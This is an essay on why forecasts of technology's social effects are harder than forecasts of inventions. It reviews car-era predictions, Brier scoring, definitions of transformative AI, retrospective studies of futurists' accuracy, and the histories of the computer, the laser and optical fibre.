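# Why the social effects of major technologies are hard to forecast, and why intelligence is easy to speculate about

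## What a forecast about a technology has to get right

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines and techniques will be able to do, by what date and at what cost. A related task is to predict how a technology will change the way people live, work and govern themselves. Past forecasters were mostly worse at predicting these social effects than at predicting the inventions themselves, for reasons that lie largely outside engineering. Intelligence, human or artificial, poses a different problem. Few people have a theory of how suburbs form, but people readily form theories about intelligence because they can consult their own minds. Many predictions about thinking machines start from one of these theories.

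### The car, as people saw it in 1900

In December 1900, the Ladies' Home Journal, an American magazine, printed predictions for the year 2001 that its writer had collected from scientists and scholars. It predicted that cars would cost less than horses did then and would replace every horse-drawn vehicle. The magazine was largely right about the car itself. The United States had 8,000 registered cars at the time. That number rose to 8.1 million in 1920 and 23.1 million in 1929, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900 - 1995* (1997).

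It also expected Americans to live in suburbs, with a trip from home to office that would take a few minutes and cost a penny. Fast traffic inside the cities would run in tunnels or on high trestles, leaving the cities "free from all noises". This forecast would have been a good guide for buying land outside town but a bad one for planning streets. Commutes grew longer, and more of them crossed county lines. According to *Suburbanization in the United States 1970-2010*, the median share of residents who worked in their home county fell from 87 to 71 percent between 1970 and 2000.

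The English novelist Wells (1902), in *Anticipations*, came closer because he started from a regularity in how people behave. He assumed that hardly anyone will travel more than about an hour each way to work. A city where people walk can therefore extend about four miles from its centre, and one where they use horses seven or eight, while cheap travel at thirty miles an hour would extend the limit to thirty miles. He inferred that the great cities would spread out until Londoners could live almost anywhere in southern England. He also described the motorway, with opposing traffic kept apart and bridges where routes crossed. But he predicted that bus companies would build those roads for their own use and that moving platforms would carry crowds through the towns, and he thought it improbable that flying would ever seriously change transport.

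Later writers were more pessimistic about such forecasts. O'Toole (2025), in *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution*, traced several of their remarks to the original texts. Isaac Asimov wrote in 1953 that predicting the car in 1880 was easy, but "it is very hard to predict a traffic problem". Robert Heinlein, in 1966, knew of no writer who had foreseen how the car would change American courtship. The editor Gardner Dozois wrote in 1972 that most science fiction can predict the car, some can predict the drive-in cinema, and almost none can predict how the drive-in changes the sexual behaviour of teenagers. These are the impressions of well-read novelists and editors rather than a systematic count, and Wells is a partial exception, but Dozois ranked the three kinds of prediction correctly by difficulty.

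### Five links from invention to social effect

To predict how an invention will affect society, a forecaster has to answer five questions: whether anyone can build it, how good and cheap it will become and when, who will adopt it, what they will use it for, and what social effects will follow. The forecaster can get any of these wrong.

Engineers could determine whether a light engine would push a carriage along a road, and by 1900 they had shown that it would. A car's price and quality depend partly on engineering, but also on factory organisation and the cost of materials. Kopecky and Suen (2004), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Suburbanization and the Diffusion of the Automobile*, report that a car in the early 1900s cost more than five times what an average household earned in a year. Adjusted for quality, the price of a new car fell by 88 percent between 1906 and 1970.

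Adoption depends on who can afford a technology and what the alternatives are, and engineers have no special insight into either. About 2 percent of American households owned a car in 1910, 33 percent in 1920, 59 percent in 1950 and 82 percent in 1970. Rising wages caused part of this increase. Even between 1952 and 1965, more than 90 percent of the richest fifth of city households had a car, compared with fewer than half of the poorest fifth. How owners use their cars also depends on how they want to live. Kopecky and Suen gave the households in their model reasons to drive besides work, such as shopping, outings and visits to friends, because these too affect where a family with a car chooses to settle.

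The effects on the shape of cities require another kind of knowledge. Economists commonly describe how a city thins out with the formula D(x) = ae^(−bx), where D is population density, x is the distance from the centre, a is the density at the centre and b is the "gradient", the rate at which density falls with distance. In 41 large American cities, the average gradient fell from 0.82 in 1900 to 0.23 in 1970. With those gradients, density three miles out would be about 9 percent of the level at the centre in 1900 and about 50 percent in 1970.

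The car was one of several causes of suburbanization. In Kopecky and Suen's model, rising incomes, cheaper cars, changing travel costs and urban population growth together account for 60 percent of the suburbanization between 1940 and 1970. They also cite estimates that a new highway through a city's centre cut the centre's population by about 18 percent, and that white households' response to the arrival of black migrants explains about a fifth of the postwar movement to the suburbs. These figures come from separate models, so they can't be added together. Suburbs are also older than the car, and 38 percent of Boston's people already lived in them by 1860. Even decades later, with census data, economists can attribute a good part of the outcome to cars and incomes but still disagree about the rest. A forecaster in 1900 would have had to guess the incomes, the highways and the racial politics.

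Experts on different links can therefore seem to contradict each other when they are answering different questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a report from the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and staff checked. It uses a coarser version of the chain with three stages: a capability exists, people deploy it widely, and society measurably changes. According to the report, computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the third. One expert may expect human-level AI by 2030 while another expects no major effect on jobs before 2045, and both may turn out to be right.

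Small doubts also compound along the chain. If a forecaster gives each of the five links a probability of 0.8, conditional on all the earlier ones holding, the whole chain has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The effect itself may be more likely than that, because it could come about by another route. The Ladies' Home Journal was right about the growth of suburbs, although the penny fare it expected to bring them about never came.

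### Forecasts, scenarios and speculation

A forecast, in the strict sense, is a statement about the future that is specific enough to check, ideally with a date and a probability. An example would have been "The United States will have more than five million registered cars in 1920, probability 30 percent." A scenario describes a possible future for people to think or plan with, and its author need not believe it is the most likely one. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, has developed three scenarios in which AI changes the economy modestly, substantially or extremely, and together they roughly cover the range of published predictions. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners work similarly, preparing for a plausible and serious contingency without first agreeing on its probability.

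Speculation is reasoning about what might happen without making a checkable claim. It is useful because a forecaster needs ideas before there is anything to quantify, and Wells thought that prophecy should be a branch of speculation and follow the scientific method. It becomes a problem when readers cannot tell which of the three they are reading. The magazine's page of 1900 predicts cheap cars, which anyone can check, alongside an English language made of "condensed words expressing condensed ideas", a claim nobody could ever settle. None of its predictions comes with a probability, so readers cannot tell a hunch from a near certainty.

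### Scoring a forecast

Stating probabilities makes a forecaster's record measurable. A forecaster is well calibrated if events occur about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 80 percent of the events given an 80 percent chance happen. A single forecast is not enough to measure calibration. If an event given an 80 percent chance does not happen, the forecaster may have judged badly, or the event may have been the one in five that a well-calibrated forecaster would expect not to happen.

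The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. A lower score is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The car forecast above, at 0.3, would have scored 0.49, since registrations passed five million well before 1920.

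The error is squared so that forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. If an event has probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The first term is zero only when q equals p. If the true probability is 0.8, a forecaster who states 0.8 can expect a score of 0.16, while one who states 0.99 can expect a worse score of about 0.20.

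Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still not be useful. Suppose five of ten possible events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A second forecaster gives 0.8 to five of the events, four of which happen, and 0.2 to the other five, one of which happens. The second forecaster is just as well calibrated but has a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.16, because those forecasts separate the likely events from the unlikely ones.

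A weather forecaster can collect hundreds of scores in a year, but someone who forecasts the social effects of a new technology may wait decades for a handful. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the main weaknesses of attempts to predict when human-level AI will arrive. People also have to agree on what would count as the event before anyone can record a 1 or a 0 for whether it happened, and no scoring rule removes that obstacle.

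### What "transformative" means

Important technologies are sometimes called "general-purpose" or "transformative". A general-purpose technology improves for a long time, spreads to most industries and prompts further inventions in them. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Calling a technology "transformative" is a claim about the size of its consequences. Writers on AI use the word most, and they mean at least three things by it.

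Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which he wrote, later found that most people misunderstood this definition, and suspected that fashionable talk of a similar-sounding "fourth industrial revolution" had confused them. The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, use a threshold in economic data. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they call AI transformative if it raises the growth of total-factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) to at least three to five times its historical average. If that average were 1 percent a year, productivity would double every 14 to 23 years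 instead of every 70. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, defines it as AI that replaces people in at least half of all economically useful work.

An outcome can meet one of these definitions but not another. For example, machines might take over half of today's work while productivity grows only moderately, which would meet the survey's definition but not the economists'. Statisticians could tell within a few years whether productivity had crossed the threshold, but a comparison with the industrial revolution may have to wait for historians.

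Neither term implies the other. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) point to nuclear weapons, which permanently changed war and diplomacy but have few economic uses, so hardly anyone calls them a general-purpose technology. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, but in their view it did not by itself remake civilisation as farming did. They propose that all transformative changes, large or small, are irreversible in practice. That seems a sensible minimum, though a change as minor as the adoption of the QWERTY keyboard comes close to meeting it.

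### Intelligence has no agreed unit

A buyer in 1900 could compare two engines by horsepower. Intelligence has no such unit and no agreed definition, yet people reason about it more confidently than they would about engines. They know what it is like to solve a problem or learn a language, and they mistake this for knowing how they do it. People understand the workings of their own minds less well than they think.

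Sarma and colleagues describe two definitions of general intelligence in machines, which show how widely careful people can disagree. One is based on the mind, and counts a machine as generally intelligent if it matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. Its proponents took these domains from a leading psychological theory of human abilities. In October 2025 they published scores that gave OpenAI's GPT-5, a model the company has since replaced, 57 percent, with serious gaps in long-term memory. Although the scores are percentages, they depend on someone's judgment about how much memory should count relative to reasoning.

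The other definition is based on results. A machine is generally intelligent if it can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, by whatever means. A system with a poor memory might meet this standard if its users found ways around the defect. The standard also changes with the economy, since people may pay for different work in 2040 than they do now.

A forecast of "general intelligence by 2040" could therefore receive a Brier score of 0.04 under one definition and 0.64 under the other, for the same machine. The choice of definition also affects decisions. In wargames held in 2024, participants' policy advice varied widely with how they defined general intelligence in machines and how much warning they believed they would have.

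## How past forecasts of technology and its effects turned out

Since the 1970s, a few researchers have checked old predictions about technology against what happened. The accuracy rates they report range from 3 percent to about 80 percent. Forecasters differ in skill, but much of this range comes from differences in scoring. One researcher counts a prediction as correct if a working prototype exists, while another requires a product that sells in large numbers. Even so, predictions about machines have tended to be more accurate than predictions about their effects on society.

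### Inventions and their effects

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made during that period with the outcomes. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. This is a poor result given how lenient the test was, since a prediction from 1890 had 86 years to come true and could count as a success before it fully had. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change. People who expected things to stay the same did about as well as people who expected change.

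The same gap appears in the figures in Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). Arb Research, a group he worked with, gathered 475 files, about a third of the nonfiction by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb marked every prediction it could find as right, wrong, or ambiguous (a category that included near misses). Karnofsky counted only the predictions made at least 30 years ahead. Most had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

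Arb also separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives the totals and the figures for capabilities, and subtracting the second from the first gives the record on all the other predictions. The table leaves out ambiguous cases.

| Writer | Right about what technology could do | Right about technology and the economy or culture |
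|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

The numbers for Asimov and Heinlein are small, but all three writers did worse in the right-hand column. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reached a similar view by reading histories of invention and old technology predictions. His impression, in *Futurism's Track Record*, is that futurists judged what was feasible far better than the educated opinion of their day, which nearly always underestimated it. He also thought they often predicted dates that were too early and, like everyone else, were poor at predicting long-term social consequences.

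### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most famous works of professional futurism. Kahn had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND before co-founding the Hudson Institute, where he studied the long-term future. The book lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely before the end of the century.

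In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities independently rate the 100 forecasts on the list (procedure described in Muehlhauser 2017). Ratings ran from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 2 meaning a good prediction that came true and 3 meaning not yet. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met this standard. One dissenter could make a forecast fail, since seven ratings of 2 and one of 4 average 2.25. The experts differed greatly in how many forecasts they accepted. They agreed most about plainly worded items, such as satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and least about vaguely worded ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

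Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including computers and communication, health, materials, defence, aerospace and the environment. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and pervasive business use of computers. The worst-rated were human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence. Albright argues that computing and communication were easier to forecast because the equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster could follow the trend. This is plausible, but Kahn and Wiener could not have known in 1967 which trends would last, as Albright did by 2002.

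They were also far too confident. They wrote that responsible people could be found who thought each innovation very likely, and that they themselves would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates." Muehlhauser considers a charitable reading, in which "very likely" meant something like 65 to 90 percent. He leans against it because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, on which its authors would have bet at odds between 1:5 and 5:1. Those odds correspond to probabilities of 17 to 83 percent, so they must have thought each of the main hundred was more than 83 percent likely.

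If Kahn and Wiener gave each innovation a 90 percent chance and 45 percent of them arrived, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving each one a 50 percent chance.

Karnofsky, who is more forgiving, thinks people often get 40 to 50 percent of their interesting predictions right but look foolish because they presented them as near certainties. He treats overconfidence as a separate fault from having nothing useful to say. This distinction is fair for a reader who wants a list of developments to watch. But an investor deciding whether to build something based on one forecast also needs an accurate probability, and Kahn and Wiener's was badly wrong.

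### Getting the date right

Forecasts can be tested more strictly by checking when an event happened as well as whether it did. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, examined nine attributes of forecasts and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. In their study, quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short horizons better than long ones. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, give the success rates from that study as 38 to 39 percent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14 percent for longer ones.

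A forecast counted as successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that date. For a forecast made in 1990 about 2000, the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), commissioned by Open Philanthropy, applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins had been one of Fye's co-authors. Her team took forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000* and reports by NASA, the United Nations and the Club of Rome. Of the 435 forecasts the team could check, 152 (35 percent) succeeded. It did not check another 326 because it lacked time or reliable records. Including those, the success rate could be anywhere from 20 percent, if all of them failed, to 63 percent, if all succeeded.

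Longer-range forecasts did no worse this time, with success rates of 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond that. The difference from the earlier study may be due to subject matter, since the earlier forecasts all concerned technology and nearly a third of the new ones concerned population. The rule for success also gets easier to meet as the horizon grows, allowing an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine on a thirty-year one.

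However, the study counts a forecast as wrong if the event arrives early. Someone who predicted in 1967 that a machine would exist in 2000 would fail if engineers had it working by 1985. Most people would say the forecaster had been right about the machine, though a manufacturer planning a factory might agree with the study. Muehlhauser, writing for Open Philanthropy, listed this among the study's defects and advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

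The comparison between methods is also weaker than it looks because it rests on so few documents. Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 38 times out of 80, while forecasts from expert opinion succeeded 10 times out of 61. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single RAND report of 1964. Within the quantitative group, one NASA document got 19 of 28 right and a United Nations report on agriculture got 2 of 10. These figures can't show whether a method succeeded because it was better, because a particular report was good, or because its subject was easy. The RAND report also predicted that infantry would have a light rocket launcher by 1984, although soldiers had carried the bazooka since 1942. Mullins's team suspected that they had misunderstood the forecasters.

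In Mullins's figures, population forecasts were correct slightly more often than technology forecasts (56 of 135, compared with 47 of 128), which suggests that society is not always harder to predict than machines. Economic forecasts did worst, with 17 of 91 correct. Populations change slowly, and most of the people who will be adults in twenty years are already alive, whereas economic growth rates can reverse within a year. The economic forecasts also came mostly from scenario exercises, which did poorly in general, so the method may partly explain their low success rate.

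### Working machines and large markets

Forecasters score much better when they only have to predict whether a machine will exist. Kott and Perconti, then at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 statements about ground warfare technology in 2020 from five sources written between 1991 and 2000. The sources included a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists made 637 judgments of the statements within their own fields. They counted a statement as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in the world had qualified a complete system through tests, put one on sale or brought one into use, even as an experiment. Kott and Perconti report an average accuracy of 0.76. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) drew on this work to tell NATO readers that such forecasts are accurate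 enough to guide research spending.

Several of Kott and Perconti's choices raised the score. They let the scientists give partial credit, and most of those who graded a prediction that combat aircraft would use tilting rotors gave it half. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view rather than the average, and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best. They had also discarded vague statements at the start, such as one about the "growing role of information". But removing caveats lowered the score, because "X may be available if research goes well" became "X will be available", which is harder to get right.

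The scientists knew the field, though as Army employees they also had some stake in it. In their grades, as in Albright's main result, forecasts about collecting and processing information did significantly better than forecasts about weapons and other equipment with physical effects.

The study covers only the early steps between invention and social effect. Kott and Perconti ignored whether armies had adopted a technology, because armies often don't adopt one until there is a war. They also left out their sources' predictions about how armies would fight, although many seemed prescient to them.

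In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) judged forecasts by sales, unlike Kott and Perconti. He examined the "breakthrough technologies" picked by MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. Only four had annual markets above $10 billion. Eight technologies that the magazine hadn't picked also passed that mark, and three of those passed $100 billion. Funk thinks the magazine paid too much attention to advances in science and too little to the other ways technologies improve. Market size is a crude measure, since a cheap vaccine may matter more than an expensive gadget. But an invention could easily pass Kott and Perconti's test and fail Funk's, and forecasts of social effects depend on people actually using the invention.

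### The telephone and the internet

Two studies looked more closely at what people expected a technology to do to society. In 1983, the communication scholar Ithiel de Sola Pool published a study of 186 predictions about the telephone, spanning 65 years. *Forecasting the Internet*, by Book and Frontani, describes his study and copies its method. People used the word "telephone" and imagined the device and its social uses throughout the nineteenth century, before anyone could build one.

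Pool divided the predictions about the telephone into three kinds: those of a use, those of a use and a resulting change in society, and those only of a social change that would follow from wide use. Most dealt with the economics of telephone service, and fewer with what two-way conversation would make possible between people. Yet few of the forecasters had analysed the market. Pool found that the best predictions came from people who considered the technology and the market together.

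Someone can forecast a technology well and still misjudge the market for it. In the late 1990s the British futurist Patrick Dixon roughly foresaw how far the cost of phone lines would fall, and concluded that by 2005 most households in wealthy countries would have several phone numbers and more lines than executives then had at work. Luu, a programmer who has graded the records of many futurists, points out that Dixon was about right on the price but wrong about its effect. Dixon also expected mobile phones to replace landlines, which gave families even less reason to install several. He also predicted that phone companies would stop recording individual calls because the record would cost more than the call. But people make only so many calls a day, each record is tiny, and Dixon himself expected computer storage to become much cheaper.

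Book and Frontani, at Elon University, catalogued 244 predictions about the internet from 1993 to 1995. They searched *Wired*, the *New York Times*, other newspapers and news magazines, and Nicholas Negroponte's book *Being Digital*. They recorded who made each prediction, its subject and which of Pool's types it belonged to. Compared with the telephone predictions, more of these were about uses and fewer were about changes in society as a whole. They also focused less on the service's cost and more on the exchange of ideas, including its effects on democracy and on relations between countries.

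The two researchers judged most of the predictions too loosely worded to measure, and they did not mark any of them right or wrong. Negroponte predicted that people would send out software agents to assemble a personal newspaper. Some people later did something like that, but he had not said how many would. An engineer told *Wired* that by 2015 violent conflicts between "virtual and actual communities" would be a permanent part of life, and a reader today could argue either that this happened or that it didn't.

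Most of the exceptions were forecasts of the number of users. Negroponte guessed that a billion people would be connected by 2000. Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, predicted 300 million by the end of the decade. Common estimates put the number of people online in 2000 at around 400 million, which is fairly close to Cerf's figure and less than half of Negroponte's.

Long-range forecasts of other kinds are also hard to check. Muehlhauser contrasts a precise forecast from 1987, that 52 percent of German women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990, with a vague one from 1964, that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The 1964 forecast did not define how accurate a weather forecast has to be to count as reliable. Even precise forecasts may be hard to check. Checking a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people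 in 2000 requires agreement on where a city ends.

Predictions about society are probably vague more often than predictions about machines, so a researcher who discards vague predictions will discard many of those about social effects. The published hit rates for social effects therefore cover only the clearly worded minority of predictions.

### Luu against Karnofsky

People who score past forecasts disagree most about those of professional futurists. Luu took the names on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked for predictions old and definite enough to check. Luu judged 7 percent of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions correct, 3 percent of the physicist Michio Kaku's and 10 percent of Dixon's. Several others had made predictions too vague or too far in the future for Luu to give them a percentage.

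Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's business partner, had credited him with 86 percent accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two late. Luu checked the list Diamandis had cited and found 4 of 59 predictions correct. Luu thinks Kurzweil's main error was to assume that nearly everything grows exponentially and to round the evidence up to fit. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. The actual rate at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

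Karnofsky, by contrast, concluded that past futurists had done fine. Asimov got 44 percent of his clear-cut predictions right, Clarke 47 percent and Heinlein 32 percent. Karnofsky judged Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. He wanted to know whether long-range forecasts about AI deserve attention, and he thought these results were good enough to conclude that they do.

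Luu objects that Karnofsky left ambiguous and near-miss cases out of the calculation, arguing that near misses should count as wrong. Counting all of those cases as wrong lowers Asimov's score to 35 percent, Clarke's to 40 and Heinlein's to 28, but each is still about three times Dixon's score or more. Luu accepts that the three writers did much better than the futurists.

A forecaster's score also depends on what the marker counts as a prediction and how strictly the marker reads it. Arb gave Asimov full credit for a passage that consists mostly of questions, such as whether computers would make the public lose interest in sport. Luu would not have marked the passage at all, because nothing that happened could have proved it wrong. He also reads each statement as written, so one false clause can make him reject a sentence that is otherwise right. Other markers are far more generous. The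 Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that Paul Crabtree found about 80 percent of the predictions in Wells's *Anticipations* at least partly right. Wells predicted motorways but expected bus companies to build them for themselves, so Crabtree could give him credit where Luu would probably give none.

Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about how to combine several judges' ratings. Volunteers had rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Karnofsky used the pooled ratings, of which 12 percent were "true" and 52 percent "false". Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction first and found that only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true". He is right that pooling distorts the results when judges can skip any questions they like. But averaging is also biased, because it pulls scores towards the middle of the scale. Only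 32 of the 105 averages (30 percent) round to "false", well below the pooled figure. Neither calculation supports a claim that Kurzweil was mostly right about 2019.

Luu's strict standard is better for deciding whether to rely on a forecast exactly as stated. Karnofsky's approach is better for judging whether a writer had the right general idea, provided that questions and truisms are excluded first.

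Luu also looked for people who had forecast well and concluded that they knew their subject in depth. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his 2004 predictions right. Microsoft executives described the rise of the web browser in the 1990s far more precisely than any futurist on Luu's list. But Luu chose these people from memory because they had been right, which he admits may bias the comparison. Microsoft's leaders were just as well informed when Steve Ballmer said the iPhone had no chance of gaining significant market share.

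Wise, who did not select forecasters for their success, found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy and that expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Book and Frontani cite a study in which secondary-school pupils were as likely as industry experts and academics to predict correctly whether a technology would succeed. Yegge and the Microsoft executives were mostly predicting the near future of their own business, software. Knowing a business may help most in predicting its next product, and much less in predicting what society will do with that product decades later.

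### Easy forecasts and famous ones

The economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of his settled public bets, but a hit rate means little without some idea of how hard the questions were. He usually bets against people who have made wild claims. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won by a month. Betting this way takes good judgment, but as Luu notes, it will not reveal a big change until the change is already very likely.

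The best way to judge the forecasters' skill would have been to ask other people the same questions at the time. If someone had polled ordinary engineers in 1967 about Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations, Albright could have compared the two sets of answers. Muehlhauser knows of no such poll. Mullins compared the forecasts in her study with random guesses and found that every forecasting method did better, but Muehlhauser finds her model of a random guess unconvincing. The success rate of random guessing is easy to calculate only when a question has a fixed set of answers, as in the forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

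Arb's markers tried to judge in hindsight how difficult each prediction had been, rating it from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Heinlein got only 1 of his 17 hardest predictions right, and many of his successes were safe statements, such as that nobody would travel in time. Clarke got 14 of his 24 hardest predictions right, or 58 percent, compared with 47 percent of his predictions overall. He may have been especially good at bold predictions, or people who know the outcome may be poor judges of how surprising it once was.

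Forecasters had little reason to be careful. Muehlhauser found that the people who made or paid for even the most prominent long-range studies seem never to have checked whether their forecasts were right.

Readers mostly see the predictions that someone has chosen to repeat. In 2014, newspapers praised a 1964 article in which Asimov had predicted what life would be like in 2014. He wrote that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road and a life-size ballet to appear inside a slowly turning transparent cube. Luu points out that this kind of selection serves prolific futurists well. Someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4 percent of them right has 20 successes to quote, and almost nobody will count the other 480.

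## Why an invention does not reveal its uses

Forecasters can learn little from a working machine about what people will eventually do with it. The economist Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) collects cases in which inventors, companies and eminent scientists misjudged inventions that had already been shown to work. Rosenberg argued that new uncertainties, most of them economic, begin once the first firm has brought a new product to market. He was disagreeing with a view he attributed to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, that the big uncertainties are over by then and other firms only have to copy the product. Rosenberg described several sources of these new uncertainties, and a careful forecaster could have done more about some than about others.

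### Judging a machine by its first version

ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, contained 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long. Even if each tube had lasted five years on average, one would have failed about every two and a half hours. Before 1950 most people who considered the matter thought a few computers could satisfy the whole world's demand, and Thomas Watson Sr., the head of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market. (The remark that the world needed five computers, which people often attribute to him, is probably apocryphal.)

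Rosenberg partly defends Watson, who was not far wrong about the computer as it existed just after the war. Watson failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper, faster and more reliable it would become. Engineers made these improvements mainly by replacing the tubes with transistors and later with integrated circuits.

Experts sometimes got the engineering itself wrong. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences considered whether a gas turbine could power an aircraft. It concluded that the turbine would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with just over one for piston engines. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower, so the committee's estimate was too high by a factor of almost 40.

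According to surveys that Rosenberg cites, companies spend around 80 percent of their research and development money on improving products that already exist. Anyone who predicts a new machine's uses is also predicting, usually without saying so, how this spending will improve it.

### The laser and the glass fibre

An invention may also need a second invention before it has much effect. Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in 1960, but telephone companies could do little with it until engineers had something to carry the light.

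Rosenberg introduces this case with a story told by Charles Townes, who worked out the design of the laser with Arthur Schawlow of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Bell's patent department at first refused to patent the laser, arguing that light waves had never been important to communications. But Bell soon changed its mind and filed an application in July 1958. The patent record reproduced by Patent Yogi gives the title as "Masers and maser communications system" (a maser is the laser's forerunner, which works with microwaves). *The Birth of the Laser* (Bromberg 1988) reports that Rudolf Kompfner, who ran radio research at Bell, already regarded optical communication as the probable next step in his field that autumn. In the article that Rosenberg quotes, Townes added that Bell's management soon came to favour the device (Townes 1969, *Квантовая электроника и технический прогресс*, Russian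 translation).

Bell's engineers therefore knew what they wanted the laser for but misjudged what would carry the light. Clouds and rain block a beam in the open air, and even in clear weather it wanders, as the engineer Charles Kao and his colleagues found at Standard Telecommunications Laboratories (STL) in England. Bell chose to send the light through hollow pipes because it was already developing them for very short radio waves, called millimetre waves, and because air seemed bound to be clearer than any solid. The pipes worked badly. In *Sand from Centuries Past*, Kao (2009) recalled tests with a lens every 100 metres in which the beam strayed outside the lenses even on still nights. *The Remarkable Fiber Optic Vision of Charles Kao*, in Optics & Photonics News, reports that one of his colleagues calculated that a tube silvered on the inside would lose 1.6 decibels per kilometre, but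 the measured loss was more than 125.

*How Charles Kao Beat Bell Labs to the Fiber-Optic Revolution* (IEEE Spectrum, 2016) reports that Kompfner considered glass fibres and asked how clear the best existing ones were. They lost about 1,000 decibels (dB) per kilometre. Every 10 dB of loss reduces the light to a tenth, so 1,000 dB leaves one part in 10¹⁰⁰, which is effectively nothing. Kao asked a glass specialist, Harold Rawson, how clear glass could be made. Rawson thought a loss of 20 dB per kilometre, which leaves 1 percent of the light, was attainable, because impurities absorbed most of the light and nobody had tried hard to remove them. Until then, light had only needed to travel a few metres through glass, inside medical instruments.

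In a forecast published in July 1966, Kao and his assistant George Hockham wrote that a loss of about 20 dB per kilometre was foreseeable if glassmakers cut the iron in the glass to one part per million, and that light scattering in the glass itself set a much lower limit, perhaps 1 dB. Kao later said the clearest glass of the time lost 200 dB per kilometre, while other accounts say 1,000, but a kilometre of it would have been useless at either figure. Kao's group then spent two years building instruments sensitive enough to test the idea. One sample of very pure glass lost only 5 dB per kilometre, at a wavelength that small semiconductor lasers could supply.

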